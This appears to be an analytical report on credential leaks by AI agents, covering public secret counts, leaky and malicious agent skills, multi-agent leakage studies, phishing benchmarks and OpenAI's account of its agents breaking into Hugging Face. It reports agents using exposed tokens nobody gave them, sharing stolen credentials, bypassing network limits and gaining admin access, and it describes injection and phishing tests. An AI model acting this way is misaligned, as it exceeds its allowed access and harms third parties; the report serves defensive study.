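A credential that an agent finds may belong to somebody else. The nightly job's owner can delete old tokens from the server, but not those that strangers have published on the internet. The main defence against the agent using those is to restrict which hosts it can contact.

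### Secrets in public code

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets. The report counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% from 2024. GitGuardian's new chart shows about 21 million for 2024, but the company had earlier reported 23.8 million, which would make the increase only 20%.

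Public commits grew faster than leaked secrets. GitGuardian reports that commits rose 43% in the same year, and Wyldcode gives the new total as about 1.94 billion. That works out to roughly 1.5 secrets per 100 commits, down from 1.6, so the number of leaked secrets rose because people and their agents made many more commits.

According to daily.dev, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, against a baseline of 1.5%. This doesn't establish that the agent caused the difference. People may use Claude Code for larger commits or for projects that connect to more services, and both give more chances to include a key. A fair comparison would match commits by size, type of project and the developer's experience.

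GitGuardian's count also doesn't measure how many leaks did harm. Many leaked secrets no longer work, or never did. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The count doesn't show whether anybody used them, and it leaves out private repositories, logs and agents' transcripts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that agents can leak secrets in temporary output that nobody stores, which a repository scanner can't find.

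GitGuardian benefits commercially from an alarming total. Its more useful finding for an owner is that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. Deleting a secret from the code doesn't revoke it, and the old version stays in the repository's history.

#### "Don't ask again"

In November 2026, researchers traced one group of leaks to a Claude Code feature meant to reduce approval prompts. When a user approves a command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project's folder. Some of those commands contained passwords and API keys, and developers then published the file with their code, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

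The security company Apiiro found about 104,000 public copies of the file, and 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained real secrets. Its full search found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, according to Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026). GitGuardian found 31,088 secrets, 5,343 of which still worked, in 23,276 repositories, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). GitGuardian's total is about twelve times Apiiro's, so the count depends heavily on where and how a company searches.

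People probably made most of these commits. InternetUA reports that the agent or its GitHub Action made the commit in 263 repositories, a small minority on either company's count. But if a maintainer had approved a command containing a password in the folder where a nightly job works, the job's agent could publish the saved password by running `git add .`. Anthropic advises in its documentation keeping the file out of the repository, and the head of Claude Code has said that his team is considering built-in secret scanning.

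#### Moltbook

Agents' credentials can also leak without any agent misbehaving. In February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let outsiders read and change the site's data. The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million API tokens, which anyone could have used to post as the agents they belonged to. Moltbook's team secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

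One wrong setting exposed all of those tokens. In a count of leaked secrets, Moltbook would outweigh thousands of separate mistakes by agents, though it is hardly evidence of how agents behave. Wiz also found private messages in which agents had shared keys for other services. Agents did disclose those keys, but nobody knows how many agents had a key and didn't share it.

### Credentials in agent skills

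A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as fetching weather forecasts. An installed skill usually runs with the agent's access, so it can read the same variables and files.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random 10% sample from SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and checked the resulting 17,022 in stages:

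1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of risky credential handling, which left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in a sandbox with Claude Code and fake credentials. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it read contained a hostile instruction. This left 1,427 skills with suspicious behaviour.
3. Three reviewers compared each skill's behaviour with its description. They cleared 907 skills that were sending credentials where they were supposed to.

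The remaining 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The results of the sandbox runs also separate accidents from attacks:

| How the skill leaked credentials | Skills |
|---|---|
| Under attack, and in no more than one of the three ordinary runs | 237 |
| Repeatedly in ordinary use, through a developer's mistake | 200 |
| Deliberately, because somebody wrote it to do harm | 83 |

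The most common mistake was leftover debugging code. Developers often print a value to check it while they work, and agent frameworks pass the model whatever a script prints. One skill for Google's office software printed its access token and refresh token. Printing and similar exposures made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the skills that leaked by mistake.

Chen and colleagues count a secret as leaked once it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill doesn't need. For most of the 520 skills, that channel was printed output, which put the secret in the agent's transcript. An outsider would still have to read the transcript or persuade the agent to repeat the secret. An owner can reduce this risk by removing secrets from a script's output before the model receives it.

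The 3.1% is a share of published skills, not of agent runs, so a skill that nobody installs counts as much as one that runs a thousand times a day. The search probably missed some leaks, because it didn't follow secrets that the code copied into another variable. The paper is also inconsistent about 54 of the skills. It reports that they leaked nothing while running, yet only skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox should have reached the reviewers.

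After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had hardcoded a credential in a skill. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks of the repositories, so the developers also had to revoke the credentials.

### What a check of the final output misses

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private information passes between agents that work together. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private facts, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but the task needed only three. They counted a channel as leaking if any of the other facts appeared in it.

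They ran the scenarios on five models and obtained 4,979 usable records. Each record covers one agent working alone and a pair of agents doing the same task:

| Where private information appeared | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of the records, the pair's final answer leaked no private information, but their messages or memory did. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and their logs contained such data even more often.

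These percentages are for leaks of personal and business data, not API keys, which a model may treat more carefully than an appointment note. The study's definition of a leak is also strict, because it includes telling a fellow agent something it doesn't need, even if nobody else sees it. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

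The study is more useful for showing where to look for leaks and how little an attack adds. The agents' messages leaked in 69.3% of scenarios without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. This breakdown contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' claim elsewhere that attacks explain the gap between the 68.8% and the 28–35% they found in a smaller test. Their "attack success rate" of 79.9% also overstates the effect of attacks, because it counts any leak during an attack, including those that would have happened anyway.

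Filters reduced leaks only in the channels they covered. In a separate test, filtering the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left leaks through internal channels at 31%. A prototype that filtered the agents' messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The article also reports that an assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading whole configuration files over ten sessions.

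An agent that requested only one variable by name would have exposed much less. But the case is an anecdote, and part of it rests on an assistant's own account of what it did wrong. TechRadar filed the story under NordLayer, a security vendor that may have supplied it.

### Agents that enter passwords on fake websites

An attacker can also get a secret by asking for it in a plausible way. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on phishing, in which a fake message or website imitates a real service. The agents held made-up passwords and personal details for 15 fictional services. The researchers recorded what the agents submitted, so the results don't depend on what the agents said they did.

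In one setting, a user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. In the other, the agent only had to sort an inbox, which is closer to unattended work. Each fake request had a genuine counterpart. The table gives results for six of the models:

| Model | Leaked when asked to log in | Genuine logins not done | Leaked while sorting the inbox | Genuine inbox requests not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
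| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small and much older Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in 76.7% of the fake login requests.

In the inbox, Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of cases, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. An agent that did nothing would never leak, so low leak rates mean little without the share of genuine requests the agent completed.

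The results also depend on what counts as a leak. In one-eighth of the fake cases, the website's address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so someone on the network could have read the password. Opus 4.8 submitted the password in 90.6% of those cases when asked to log in. Those cases account for more than a third of its leaks in that setting, and its leak rate would be about 23% without them.

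Giving GPT-5-mini the service's official address and telling it to compare that address with the link cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%. The model also completed more of the genuine logins. A broker that ties each key to one host makes the same comparison in code. The broker doesn't protect other private details the agent can read, such as an account number, and the agents in this test often submitted those too.

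### Credentials that agents found for themselves

The fullest record of agents using credentials they found is a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. It describes how OpenAI's agents, while taking a test of hacking skills in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The behaviour had started earlier, in training. On 13 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't find. It suspected Hugging Face had the file, so it searched there with a user's token that was exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository.

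In July, the agents used credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and then to extend their access. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes, and shared them with other agents. The agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain credentials for its internal systems. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

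The two companies noticed at different times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity in a test, and they let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
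| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within three days of its end, while OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

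In September, OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour by its models. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, the models used leaked keys, uploaded data publicly and bypassed network limits. Such a search could find many working keys, even if only a small share of the 28.65 million secrets GitGuardian counted were still valid.

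Outside testers saw similar behaviour. OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had exposed publicly. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, a model found and used credentials for a real website, apparently because it mistook the site for part of the exercise.

### Tests and ordinary use

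These cases are a poor guide to how the nightly job will behave. The models in the Hugging Face intrusion ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, and the main one was a research prototype not meant for release. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The testers also told agents to break into things, and the UK institute hadn't told its agents exactly how they could use the internet.

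But agents that weren't told to hack have also used tokens nobody gave them. The agent that used an exposed token on 13 May was looking for a data file, and the PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing routine work. Each agent hit an obstacle and turned to somebody's token, with no attacker involved. These two cases are enough reason for an owner to plan for this failure, but not enough to estimate how often it happens.

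The number of agents involved doesn't provide a frequency either. Forlini reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the July events, and that some 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. Because the agents were sharing credentials and methods, they weren't 1,200 separate trials, and an agent working alone might never have found the credentials.

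Vulnerability reports don't show how common an attack is either. When Microsoft got the Claude Code GitHub Action to expose its key, it proved only that the attack was possible. Incidents become public only if somebody notices them and chooses to report them. OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies, so its agents may look worse than those of a company that has published nothing.

### What a usable rate would require

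None of these figures gives the chance that an unattended job will leak a secret tonight. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that researchers still lack benchmarks for leaks under realistic development conditions. A useful study would need:

- A count of all the runs in which the agent could have failed, as well as those in which it did.
- Current models with the safeguards, tools and tasks that people actually use.
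- Planted credentials that report any use, and a search for them in every channel, including transcripts and messages between agents.
- Separate results for accidents, attacks and found credentials, with the share of legitimate work completed in each.
- Independent runs, or an analysis that treats a group of communicating agents as one case.

For found credentials, it helps to split the rate into parts:

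rate per run = P(the agent meets an obstacle) × P(a usable credential is within reach) × P(the agent uses it)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose the nightly job meets an obstacle one night in twenty, an old token is always on the disk, and the agent uses it on 2% of those nights. The chance of misuse is then one in a thousand per night, or about 31% over a year. The owner can't easily measure the 2%, and it may change with the next model, but deleting the old token removes that risk whatever the percentage is.

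Low rates also take many runs to establish. If an agent completes n independent runs without a leak, the highest plausible leak rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A year of nightly runs without a leak therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.8% per run. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take more than eight years of nightly runs without a leak, all on the same model and settings. The owner would do better to run a copy of the job about 3,000 times in a sandbox with planted credentials, and to repeat the test when the model changes.
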